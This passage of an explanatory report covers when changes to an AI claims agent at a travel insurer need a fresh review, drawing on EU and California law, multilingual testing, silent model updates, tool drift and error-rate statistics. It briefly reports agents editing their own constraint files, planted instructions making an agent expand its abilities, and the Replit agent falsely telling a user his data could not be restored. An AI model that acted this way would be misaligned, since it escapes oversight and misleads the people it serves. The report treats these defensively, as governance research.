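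The same agent, with the same instructions and tools, would be high-risk if the insurer contracted with a government to run part of a public health scheme. Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care.

California's privacy rules mostly don't apply because they cover insurers only for personal information outside the state's Insurance Code, and information that an insurer collects to decide a claim generally falls under that code. The insurer can still use the three conditions for human involvement as a good description of what its handlers should be doing.

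A different California law fits the new use much more closely. Since January 2025, it has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The law may cover a travel policy, depending on how the policy is classified. If it does, the insurer's ordinary claims handlers can't review the agent's drafts because they aren't clinicians. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, a law signed in September 2026 similarly bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, but the insurer is not a hospital or clinic.

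The insurer could also trigger stricter rules without changing anything for claimants. Suppose a manager who is deciding whom to dismiss asks the agent to rank the handlers by how many drafts they correct. The agent already has the data, so this request may be the only change. The EU lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. California's new employment law would require someone to corroborate the ranking if the manager primarily relied on it.

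### An agent that only summarises

Suppose the agent condenses 40 pages of medical reports into a one-page summary without making a recommendation, and the handler decides whether the treatment was necessary. In one case, the summary leaves out a line saying that the patient couldn't safely fly home without surgery, and the handler refuses the claim.

The Commission's draft guidelines include a very similar case involving public health benefits. They exempt a system that only summarises medical reports, provided the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The same software can therefore be exempt in one office and high-risk in another where case handlers work only from the summaries.

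The condition has a weakness, because a handler may rely on the summary to find out which information is relevant. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement, so a system that does this isn't performing a narrow procedural task. Leaving something out of a summary involves a similar judgement. The draft doesn't explain why labelling a page less useful is more serious than omitting it. A summary that gives a page number for every fact and lists the pages it didn't use would make the handler's check more realistic.

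The workload also makes it tempting to skip the reports. At a minute a page, reading 1,000 files of 40 pages takes about 670 hours a month, while reading only the summaries, at three minutes each, takes 50 hours. If the insurer used this reduction in hours to justify the agent, it expected its handlers not to read the reports.

The insurer can test whether the summary decides the outcome by giving two groups of handlers the same 40 old files, in each of which a single fact settled the claim. Both groups would have the full reports, but one would get accurate summaries and the other would get summaries that omit that fact. If the handlers really review the reports, the two groups should reach much the same decisions. If the group with incomplete summaries gets 30 of the 40 wrong and the other gets 2 wrong, the summary is deciding most of these claims. The insurer should then treat the agent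 as making the decision, even if its official role is only to summarize.

### Harmful uses outside the law, and harmless ones inside it

Legal categories are sometimes a poor guide to harm. Under the Commission's draft, a public system that checks people's eligibility for a mammogram and invites them to one is high-risk, while a private insurer's agent that refuses to pay for an operation probably isn't. Lawmakers have also worried about covering too much. California's governor vetoed a broader version of the employment law in 2025, complaining that it would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes Colorado's retreat from its original law to complaints from the federal government and industry that it was too prescriptive.

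The legal categories also change for reasons unrelated to the people affected. The AI Omnibus delayed the EU's high-risk duties by 16 months, but a job applicant wrongly rejected in 2026 loses as much as one wrongly rejected in 2028. If an organisation reviewed its agents only when the law required it, it would have dropped some planned reviews this year even though the agents had not improved.

These are good reasons not to assume a use is safe because no legal duty applies, but much weaker reasons to ignore the legal lists, which are as quick to apply as any other list of triggers. In hiring, credit and public benefits, a person can lose a job or a home because of a mistake, and often can't go elsewhere. If the use turns out to be harmless, as with the mammogram invitations, the review can be short, though the organisation still has to meet its legal duties.

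The insurer should therefore count the move to medical necessity decisions as material even where no new law applies, because each uncaught error now does far more harm. Local law determines what the review must cover, such as whether the reviewer needs a medical licence and what the refusal letter must contain.

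## More people affected, and different people

An agent's role can also change when it starts to affect more people, or different kinds of people, even if its data, permissions and legal duties stay the same. These people are often not its users. The travel insurer's claims agent has a few dozen users, the handlers who read its drafts, but it affects 10,000 claimants a month, as well as their families and the hospitals that treat them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction between someone who types a query into a search engine and someone whose face a recognition system scans.

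IMDA lists biased treatment of different demographic groups as a risk of agents and gives examples including grants and hiring. But its table of risk factors has no row for how many people an agent affects or who they are. The table below links four changes in the number or makeup of the people affected to the loss formula.

| Change to the claims agent's role | What grows or changes | Term it moves first |
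|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many claimants of the same kind | Number of people | Actions |
| Claims in a new language or from a new region | Kind of people | Error rate |
| Claims from travellers over 80 | Kind of people | Mean loss |
| Customers, not handlers, put questions to the agent | Users | Catch rate |

The catch rate falls in the last row because users often check the agent's answers, and customers are less able to do this than handlers. A handler who gets a wrong answer about ski cover can look up the policy wording and may recognise the mistake from experience, while a customer may believe the answer and cancel a trip.

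If only the number of people affected grows, the expected loss grows in proportion. If the insurer goes from 10,000 claims a month to 100,000, with the same mix of claimants and ten times as many handlers, the expected loss rises from $6,000 to $60,000, but each claim still has a 0.4% chance of a wrong decision.

### Why a pilot can miss a small group

Suppose 1% of the new claimants write in a language that the insurer's tests barely covered, and the agent gets 20% of their drafts wrong instead of 2%. The overall error rate hardly moves:

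overall error rate = (0.99 × 2%) + (0.01 × 20%) = 2.18%

A pilot of 500 claims would contain about 5 from this group. The agent has about a 33% chance of getting all 5 right (0.8^5). Even if it gets one wrong, the pilot will also contain about ten errors from everyone else, so the problem won't stand out unless someone sorts the errors by group. At 100,000 claims a month, the group has 1,000 claims and the agent gets 200 of them wrong.

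If the handlers catch 80% of those errors, 40 take effect. But handlers who can't read the claimants' letters have to rely on the agent's own translation. If they catch only 20%, 160 errors take effect, and a claimant in this group is 40 times as likely as the others to get a wrong decision.

The insurer could find this out more efficiently by running the agent on 50 old claims from the group than by running a larger pilot. A random sample would need about 5,000 claims to include 50 of them. With 50 claims from the group, the insurer would expect one error if the error rate is 2% and ten if it is 20%, so those rates are easy to tell apart. A smaller gap, such as 4% against 2%, would take about 500 of the group's claims to detect.

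### Unequal performance across languages

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's performance depends on language. They translated 805 English tasks into 11 languages, including German, Arabic and Hindi, and ran the same agents three times in each language. Native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations and judged 94% of those good enough to answer.

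Accuracy on real-world tasks, such as finding information on the web, fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages. In security tests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.7% to 47.3%. Results in mathematics and programming barely changed, probably because formulas and code are the same in every language. A claims agent reads letters and doctors' notes, so its work is closer to the tasks where accuracy fell.

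Translating every request into English beforehand recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Hofman and colleagues also examined tasks that the web research agent solved in English but failed in every other language. In 85.7% of these cases, the agent's first plan followed the instruction more closely in English. An insurer that checks only the accuracy of the agent's letter translations could therefore miss errors in how the agent acts on those letters.

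The models in that study, such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5-mini, are no longer current, and newer ones may have smaller gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored the safety of models' responses in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in English and overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Since the overall figure includes English, Gemini averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. A perfect safety score doesn't show that a model reads a Hindi medical report as accurately as an English one, so the insurer still has to test its own agent on its own claims. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) argues that safety work on language models still centres on English, and that the growing use of agents makes this more worrying.

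### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also perform differently from one hospital to the next. In 2018, Epic, a US company that makes software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a statistical model, not an AI agent. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its "area under the curve" was 0.63, which means it would give a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

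That was substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study. Different definitions of sepsis, more than different patients, may explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while his team defined its onset and timing differently. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results also varied widely between outside tests of the model, from 0.47 to 0.83.

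Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version had an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site.

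Even so, the sites needed very different settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. At these settings, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients. An insurer that takes its agent into a new country has the same reason to repeat its tests.

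### One agent in place of many people

A claim form dated 03/04/2026 means 4 March to an American and 3 April to a Briton. If 50 handlers process British claims in an American office, some will misread the date and others will read it correctly. One agent may misread it every time and refuse every claimant whose policy then seems to have started after the date on the form. Even if the agent makes no more errors in total than the handlers did, its errors all affect the same kind of person. A claimant who appeals may get the same answer if the same agent drafts the reply.

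The problem can extend across organisations that share an algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues call it "outcome homogenization" and measure it with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of loan applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of people who apply to all three are wrongly rejected by all three. If the banks use the same algorithm and criteria, 10% are, which is 100 times as many.

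People also share biases, but to different degrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on hiring in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant rejected by one firm might do better at another. In their own experiments, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method. The experiments used small models by today's standards, so they don't settle how often two agents built on the same modern model would fail the same person.

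Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one organisation using it alone. An employer that adopts its competitors' more accurate tool can therefore improve its own choices while helping to make hiring worse across the industry.

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Once the first employer hires its top candidate, the candidate it ranked second may become the next employer's top choice. They find more convincing the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, since it loses the benefit of combining several different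 judgements.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs doesn't carry over well to insurance claims. An insurer should pay every valid claim, however many there are, so a wrongful refusal doesn't free a place for anyone else. But they also point out that bias may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The insurer could correct the agent's reading of dates once for every claimant, but would have to retrain its handlers one by one. This advantage depends on someone comparing results between groups of claimants.

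### Patient populations and intended use

Under US medical-device regulation, a new group of patients may count as a change in a device's intended use, even if its software stays the same. Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making a major change in the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

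A device's labelling includes its indications for use, which describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, the FDA advises manufacturers to focus on these indications when assessing labelling changes, and warns that a very subtle change can have a very significant impact. A manufacturer that extends a device from adults to children may therefore need a new clearance, even if it has not altered any code. It needs one if the change is major or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

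Manufacturers can also get some future changes to AI devices authorised in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that they consider the device's intended populations, by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and show that the device will stay safe and effective across them. An insurer could similarly list in its approval the languages, countries and age groups on which it tested the agent.

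The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, is stricter. It calls for a full new assessment whenever an organisation applies a system to "new populations", however small. Neither its list of triggers nor the 510(k) rule mentions an increase in the number of people of the same kind.

### Cases that are harder to judge

Leaving out growth in the number of people affected is reasonable up to a point. If the claims agent gets twice as many claims from the same kinds of traveller, and the insurer doubles its staff and audits, nobody's individual risk rises. The change is still material if the total loss or the exposure to a systematic fault exceeds what the insurer approved. Growth also brings in rare cases. If one claimant in 20,000 has had an organ transplant, the agent sees such a claim about once every two months at 10,000 claims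 a month, but five times a month at 100,000. The insurer can't assume that its old tests included such a claim.

A change can be material even when the number of people affected falls. Suppose the insurer moves the agent from its 10,000 ordinary claims to 500 claims a month from travellers over 80 who are in hospital abroad. At the usual error and catch rates, 2 errors a month take effect. If each means a patient must pay $5,000 for treatment, the monthly loss is $10,000, compared with $6,000 at the approved baseline. Seriously ill people are also less able to complain, so the insurer may take longer to notice a fault.

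People who never deal with the agent are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the insurer extends the agent to liability claims, and a customer on a hired bicycle injures a pedestrian. The agent reads the customer's account and recommends refusing to pay the pedestrian's medical bills. The pedestrian may not know that the agent exists and has no chance to correct the customer's story. The change is material because the agent's errors now harm people who weren't considered when it was approved, even though the number of users hasn't changed and the insurer's customers have no reason to complain.

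### What a narrow release costs

Restricting an agent to the groups it has been tested on also withholds its benefits from everyone else. Wong and colleagues (2026) report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, although the second was better at all four sites they studied. Keeping an old system can therefore be worse for patients. They don't explain why these organisations hadn't switched, so this isn't evidence that reviews caused the delay.

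The insurer faces a similar choice over the 1,000 monthly claims in the new language. Suppose a claim takes ten days without the agent and two with it. Excluding the group for a month then adds 8,000 days of waiting in total. If the agent would have got only 2% of their drafts wrong, the group gained very little from the delay. If it would have got 20% wrong and the handlers couldn't read the letters, the delay spared 160 people a wrong decision. A test on 50 old claims might take only a few days, so the insurer has little reason either to include the group untested or to exclude it for long. After the test, it could release the agent to that group in stages.

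The test should also compare the agent with the service the group gets now. If handlers working without the agent make the wrong decision in 25% of these claims, an agent that reduces this to 16% helps the group, even though its members still fare far worse than other claimants. Withholding the agent from them until it treats everyone equally would leave more of them with wrong decisions.

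## Changes that nobody submits for review

A list of triggers works only if somebody notices the change. The travel insurer can require a review before anyone gives the claims agent a new permission, but the people who would ask for a review never find out about some changes. A vendor can replace the model without changing its name, a connected tool can gain functions, and an agent can rewrite its own instructions or memory. Permissions can also build up in steps too small to trigger a review, and the agent's surroundings can change even if the agent doesn't.

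### A new model behind the same name

Suppose the claims agent uses a vendor-hosted model that the insurer selects by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the vendor can point to a newer version at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a customer who didn't read the notes would have had no obvious sign that the model had changed.

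Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine model providers. Only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's published safety tests. One person did the scoring, though a co-author later audited the evidence.

Choosing a snapshot avoids the alias problem, but a vendor can still change the safety filters or hidden instructions around the model. The same model can behave differently on another company's servers. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't. Snapshots also expire, so choosing one mostly gives the insurer time to test the replacement.

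In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes from the outside. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some providers return these probabilities. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) and checked whether the probabilities had shifted sharply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The changes occurred at seven of the ten providers, and none were at OpenAI.

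The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a particular change, although one said it makes changes regularly. But the check costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint. If its provider returns the probabilities, the insurer could run the check and repeat its tests on past claims whenever the check detects a change.

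### Tools that gain functions

Suppose the insurer connects the claims agent to a flight-data service to look up delays, and the service later adds a function for requesting refunds from airlines. If the agent automatically loads the service's current list of tools, it can use the new function the same day. Surapani and colleagues call this "tool-set drift" and point out that it can expand the actions available to an agent without anyone deploying new code. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's description.

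A tool can also start doing something different while keeping its name. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that an organisation should approve a specific piece of code, not a tool's name. Under its proposal, the organisation records a hash of the tool's code, and of the other software it depends on, when it approves the tool. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. If a hash later differs, the tool can't run until someone reviews it. The researchers demonstrated attacks with tools they had written, so their work doesn't show how often malicious updates occur.

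A tool may even change between a decision and its execution. If a handler approves a request to "archive" a claim, and an update then makes the same command delete it, the approval permits a deletion the handler never reviewed. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a prototype that ties each request to the version of the tool available when the model made the request. The prototype uses a signed credential that includes a hash of the tool's description.

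If a vendor runs the tool on its own servers, the insurer can hash the tool's description but not its code. The insurer can still keep a list of permitted functions and block all others, so that a new refund function stays blocked until somebody approves it.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents can install plugins, connect to new tools, edit their own instructions or create further agents. Surapani and colleagues note that when a coding agent installs a software package, it gains the ability to do anything the package can do. The earlier approval then no longer describes what the agent can do. Planted instructions also become more dangerous, because an attacker can use them to make the agent install an extension that expands its abilities for the rest of the session.

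An agent may loosen its own rules too. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests agents over several turns of conversation, argues that an agent may have substantially modified itself under the EU's AI Act if it alters the file containing its constraints. The simplest protection is to store that file where the agent can read it but not change it.

Forbidding changes to memory is harder, since an agent with persistent memory is supposed to write to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends checking information before the agent stores it long term and saving copies of the memory so that the organisation can restore an earlier version. It also recommends monitoring for drift independently of the agent. An agent's own reports aren't enough because they can be wrong, as when the Replit agent told its user that he couldn't restore his data.

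### A fingerprint of the configuration

Surapani and colleagues suggest a way to catch many of these changes at once. Software would compute a fingerprint of the agent's configuration from its instructions, the name of its model, its list of tools and the state of its memory. For the claims agent, this could work as follows:

1. When the insurer approves the agent, it computes the fingerprint and issues a login tied to it.
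2. Before each action, software outside the agent computes the fingerprint again.
3. If the fingerprints match, the action can go ahead. If they differ, the login stops working until someone reviews the change and issues a new one.

Computers use a similar technique, called measured boot, to detect altered software when they start. For agents, it remains a direction for research.

Wording is the main difficulty, because a hash shows that a text has changed but not whether its meaning has. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions cancels the login, and so does deleting the rule about serious injuries. If the insurer edits the instructions every week, reviewers will get about 50 cancelled logins a year, most of them for harmless edits, and may start approving them by habit. The software could ignore spelling and punctuation, but changing "a handler must approve" to "a handler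 may approve" replaces one word and removes a safeguard. A language model could compare the two versions' meanings, but it might miss the same change.

Memory changes even more often. If the agent stores a note after every claim, its fingerprint changes 333 times a day. The insurer could hold new notes in a separate area that the agent doesn't read, then add them to its memory once a week after someone has checked them.

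The fingerprint also misses a silent model swap if it contains only the model's alias. To catch one, the insurer would need a hash of the model itself from the vendor. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash, so this is technically possible.

### Five small changes

An organisation can look at every change and still lose track of their combined effect. Suppose the insurer requires a full review only when a change raises the expected loss by more than 50%. Over a year, the claims agent gains five abilities that each raise the loss by 30%, so none of them requires a full review.

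| New ability | Expected monthly loss | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (approved baseline) | $6,000 | – | – |
| Reads customers' emails | $7,800 | 30% | 30% |
| Corrects customers' addresses | $10,140 | 30% | 69% |
| Sends reminders about missing documents | $13,182 | 30% | 120% |
| Closes claims when nobody replies | $17,137 | 30% | 186% |
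| Works through the weekend unattended | $22,278 | 30% | 271% |

If the insurer compares each version with the previous one, all five changes pass, although together they multiply the loss by 1.3^5, or about 3.7. If it compares each version with the approved baseline, the second change exceeds the threshold. Even without the baseline comparison, a list of triggers might catch some of these abilities by type.

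Losses can multiply like this when the changes interact. For example, the agent might enter a wrong address, send a reminder there, get no reply and close a valid claim. If each ability instead added $1,800, the total would be $15,000. The comparison with the previous version would then be even more misleading, because the fifth change would raise the loss by only 14%.

The total is also easier to measure than any single step. Suppose the whole increase came from the agent's error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 2% to 2.6%, the insurer would need to check about 9,800 drafts from each version, almost a month's work for the agent. Detecting the full increase, from 2% to 7.4%, would take only about 240 from each.

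But the baseline can also gradually rise. If reviewers approve the second change, $10,140 becomes the new baseline, and no change exceeds the threshold again until the fourth. The approval should also set a limit in dollars, such as $12,000 a month, that only the executive who accepted the original risk can raise.

### A change in the environment alone

A fingerprint of the configuration can't detect a change like the market disruption in Shajari's trading example, because the agent itself stays the same. The organisation has to monitor the conditions that its tests assumed.

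An airline's collapse would be obvious within a day, but slow changes are easier to miss. If the average claim grows by 2% a month, no month looks unusual compared with the one before, but after a year the average claim is about 27% larger. As with permissions, the insurer should compare current conditions with those at the last approval.

Even if the organisation notices the change, actions it has already approved may still be waiting to take effect. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under version 41 of the agent's permissions and queues it. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. The software that submits orders rejects the queued order because its version is out of date, and the order needs a new approval. The insurer could label queued payments with the permissions version too, so that restricting the agent after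 an airline's collapse also stops payments approved the day before.

### Whether learning is a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification makes a high-risk system legally "new", so it needs a new assessment, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains. It isn't always clear whether an agent that learns from its work has been substantially modified.

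The Act partly addresses this problem. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) points to Article 43(4), which exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the provider defines in advance an "envelope" of allowed updates and expected shifts in performance.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Planned adaptation.** Choosing among documented tools or using information from the current session isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
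- **Continued training.** Updating the model with data from live use may be one if the first assessment didn't cover it.
- **Unplanned drift.** An agent may gradually change how it works, for example as its memory grows. This is the hardest case.

They argue that without a defined boundary for the agent's running state, substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design". Suppose an agent refuses 12% of claims in March and 15% in June. The provider can measure the difference, but unless it defined the permitted behaviour first, it can't tell whether the agent has left the range covered by the assessment. The argument applies most strongly to gradual drift, because some changes, such as an agent suddenly refusing every claim, are obvious without a defined range.

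The law doesn't set a range either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of an update that cut a model's rate of urgent-care recommendations from 29.0% to 10.8%. It notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold, so even a drop that large requires a legal judgement. The EU's general guide to product rules has a test for software changes, but Nannini and colleagues point out that the test assumes a distinct update, and an agent may drift without one.

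A provider can make the boundary easier to measure by restricting what may change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* proposes a credit system whose agent may change only the software around its model, using a fixed set of edits. Each edit must pass an automated gate, which logs acceptances and rejections. The design does not monitor for bias, though, so an edit could pass the gate and still make the agent treat some applicants worse.

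The insurer could similarly let its agent store notes on how hospitals lay out their invoices but not on what the policy covers. It could also require the agent's refusal rate on a fixed set of past claims to stay within one percentage point of the approved rate.

### Agents missing from the list

An organisation can't run these checks on an agent it doesn't know about. Unregistered agents, which Surapani and colleagues call "shadow agents", may use an employee's access or a shared key, so the database's records don't show that an agent was involved. The consultancy Bain recommends a central registry of every agent, including pilots, that records its owner, permissions, degree of autonomy and permitted models. Surapani and colleagues would also record which data sources can influence each agent and which other agents it can create.

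Good evidence on how many organisations keep such a registry is hard to find. Surapani and colleagues warn that figures on related questions, such as how often organisations can trace agents' actions, come from vendor or industry-association surveys and are only indicative. Even an independent survey would miss agents that managers don't know exist.

The insurer can estimate how many agents its registry is missing by comparing it with a second source. Suppose the registry lists 20 agents, while the insurer's bills for language models show 15, of which 12 are in the registry. This suggests that the registry covers about 80% of the insurer's agents, or 20 of about 25. The true total is probably higher, because an employee who avoids the registry may also avoid the company's billing.

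Stricter reviews can widen the gap. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome governance drives people to create agents in secret, and recommend making registration easier than avoiding it. The insurer could let staff register an agent in five minutes and immediately get a login for one low-risk folder, and require a longer review only if the agent needs more access.

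## What must be shown before the changed agent runs

Once an organisation has found a change and judged it material, someone has to decide whether the changed agent may run. That decision needs evidence about the new role, and the review takes seven steps:

1. Describe the change against the approved baseline.
2. Decide its tier.
3. Name the evidence needed, and the result that counts as a pass.
4. Test the agent.
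5. Release it in stages.
6. Set the conditions for withdrawing it.
7. Record the new baseline.

The pass mark must be set before testing, because people who have seen the results can usually find a standard that the agent meets. AWS lists checkpoints without criteria as a common mistake, because approvers then make inconsistent decisions.

Suppose the travel insurer wants its claims agent to pay delayed-flight claims without a handler. These claims pay a fixed $100, and 2,000 arrive each month. The agent may pay a claim but not refuse one, and it passes doubtful claims to a handler.

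### Describing the change and deciding its tier

The team's request might read "automate flight-delay claims", which covers three changes. The agent would gain the power to commit the insurer and to move money, and the handlers would stop checking its work. These changes are easier to see if the request sets each part of the old and new operating roles side by side. The request should also describe the agent's effective permissions, so if its login could pay a medical claim, the reviewer has to assess that power too.

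A change that gives the agent more autonomy falls in AWS's strictest tier, so several people have to approve it. AWS recommends running automated tests before anyone reads the request, so reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail.

### Matching the evidence to the change

Good evidence about one term of the loss formula can't replace missing evidence about another. For example, a low error rate doesn't show that the insurer can recover a mistaken payment. The table below gives an interpretation of which term each trigger mainly affects and what evidence would address that trigger.

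| Trigger | Term it mainly moves | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data or a system of record | Mean loss; error rate if the records are wrong | Attempts to extract data with restricted accounts and planted instructions; a sample of records compared with another source |
| Permission to write, change or delete | Cost of reversing; irreversible share | Forbidden actions tried with the agent's own login on a copy of the database; a timed restore from backup |
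| Permission to send, approve or pay | Irreversible share | Duplicate and oversized payments tried against a test copy of the payment system |
| Less human review | Catch rate | The handlers' catch rate on deliberately wrong drafts; the agent's error rate without them |
| More speed or longer runs | Actions; time to detection | Complete runs of the planned length; a timed emergency stop at full speed |
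| Legally regulated decisions | Mean loss; cost per breach | A legal check of finished decisions and letters; a test of whether the reviewers really decide |
| More people, or different people | Actions; error rate | Separate results for each new group |
| New model or instructions | Error rate; catch rate | Old and new versions compared on the same past claims, with errors sorted by kind |
| Changed environment | Error rate; mean loss | Current claims compared with the mix of claims in the tests |

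The flight-delay change falls under two of these triggers. The insurer needs to know how often the agent is wrong without a handler, how many of those errors the handlers now catch, and whether the payment system would block a second payment or one above $100.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

After n independent cases without an error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3/n. For example, 150 cases without an error are enough to conclude that the rate is below 2%, and 3,000 are enough for 0.1%. This follows because an agent that gets each case wrong with probability p gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is less than 5% when p is above about 3/n.

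Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The insurer can work backwards from the loss it will accept:

clean cases needed = 3 × actions × mean loss per error ÷ acceptable loss

Suppose a company handles 2,000 flight-delay cases a month and each mistaken payment costs it $100. If it accepts $600 a month in mistaken payments, it needs 3 × 2,000 × $100 ÷ $600 = 1,000 cases without an error, which support an error rate below 0.3%. If each error cost $1,320, like the irreversible errors in the baseline example, it would need 13,200 cases.

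A good agent can easily fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, a third of the limit, completes 1,000 cases without an error only 37% of the time. The insurer could instead decide beforehand to allow one error. The upper limit is then about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 1,600 cases. The insurer shouldn't start with 1,000 cases and add more each time an error appears, because repeated attempts give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

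Testing can't show that a disaster is very rare. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a leak is below one in 10,000 a month, the insurer would need about 30,000 months without one. It has to make a leak impossible or limit its size instead, for example by removing the agent's access to the data. Limits enforced by ordinary software are much easier to test than an agent's behaviour. If the payment system applies the same rule every time, a few attempts to pay $101 can show that a $100 cap works.

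### When the 3/n rule fails

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule requires independent cases with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Test claims often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 test claims come from only 20 delayed flights, and the agent treats everyone on a flight alike. The agent has then passed closer to 20 independent tests, which support only an upper bound of 15%.

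Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem. IMDA recommends running tests several times and with small variations, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. This is a good way to find unstable behaviour, but 20 runs on each of 150 claims don't provide the evidence that 3,000 independent claims would.

The probability of failure also has to stay the same after the test. Finding no failures on English claims provides little evidence about Hindi ones, and an attacker who plants instructions in a document picks the cases where the agent is most likely to fail.

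The rule also assumes that the people marking the test notice every error. If they miss 20% of errors, 1,000 cases with no recorded errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 0.375%. A more common mistake is to fix the agent after each failure and rerun the same cases until they all pass. The agent has then been fitted to those cases, so the insurer needs new ones that the agent's developers haven't seen.

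Even when the rule holds, 3/n is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Suppose the old agent gets 1% of flight-delay claims wrong, and its replacement makes no errors in 150 tests. If the insurer enters the 3/n limit of 2% in the loss formula, the new agent looks twice as bad as the old one, even though no test suggests it is worse. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such caution can backfire when the limit is used in a later decision. They recommend being "candid" instead of "conservative", by combining the test results with whatever else is known. The 150 error-free tests aren't strong evidence of an improvement either, since an agent with a 1% error rate would have a 22% chance of passing them all.

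*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits makes the result even more pessimistic. The insurer should use 3/n to check a claim such as "below 0.3%", and its best estimates to compare two agents.

### Why old logs are not enough

After a year, the insurer has a log of 24,000 drafts for delayed-flight claims, far more than any test it is likely to run. From the log, it can count how often handlers corrected the drafts and how many a new payment limit would have blocked. But the log contains no payments, because the agent couldn't make any, so the insurer can't tell from it whether the agent would pay twice if the bank's reply arrived late, or try another account if a payment failed. Claimants may also behave differently once they learn that no person checks these claims.

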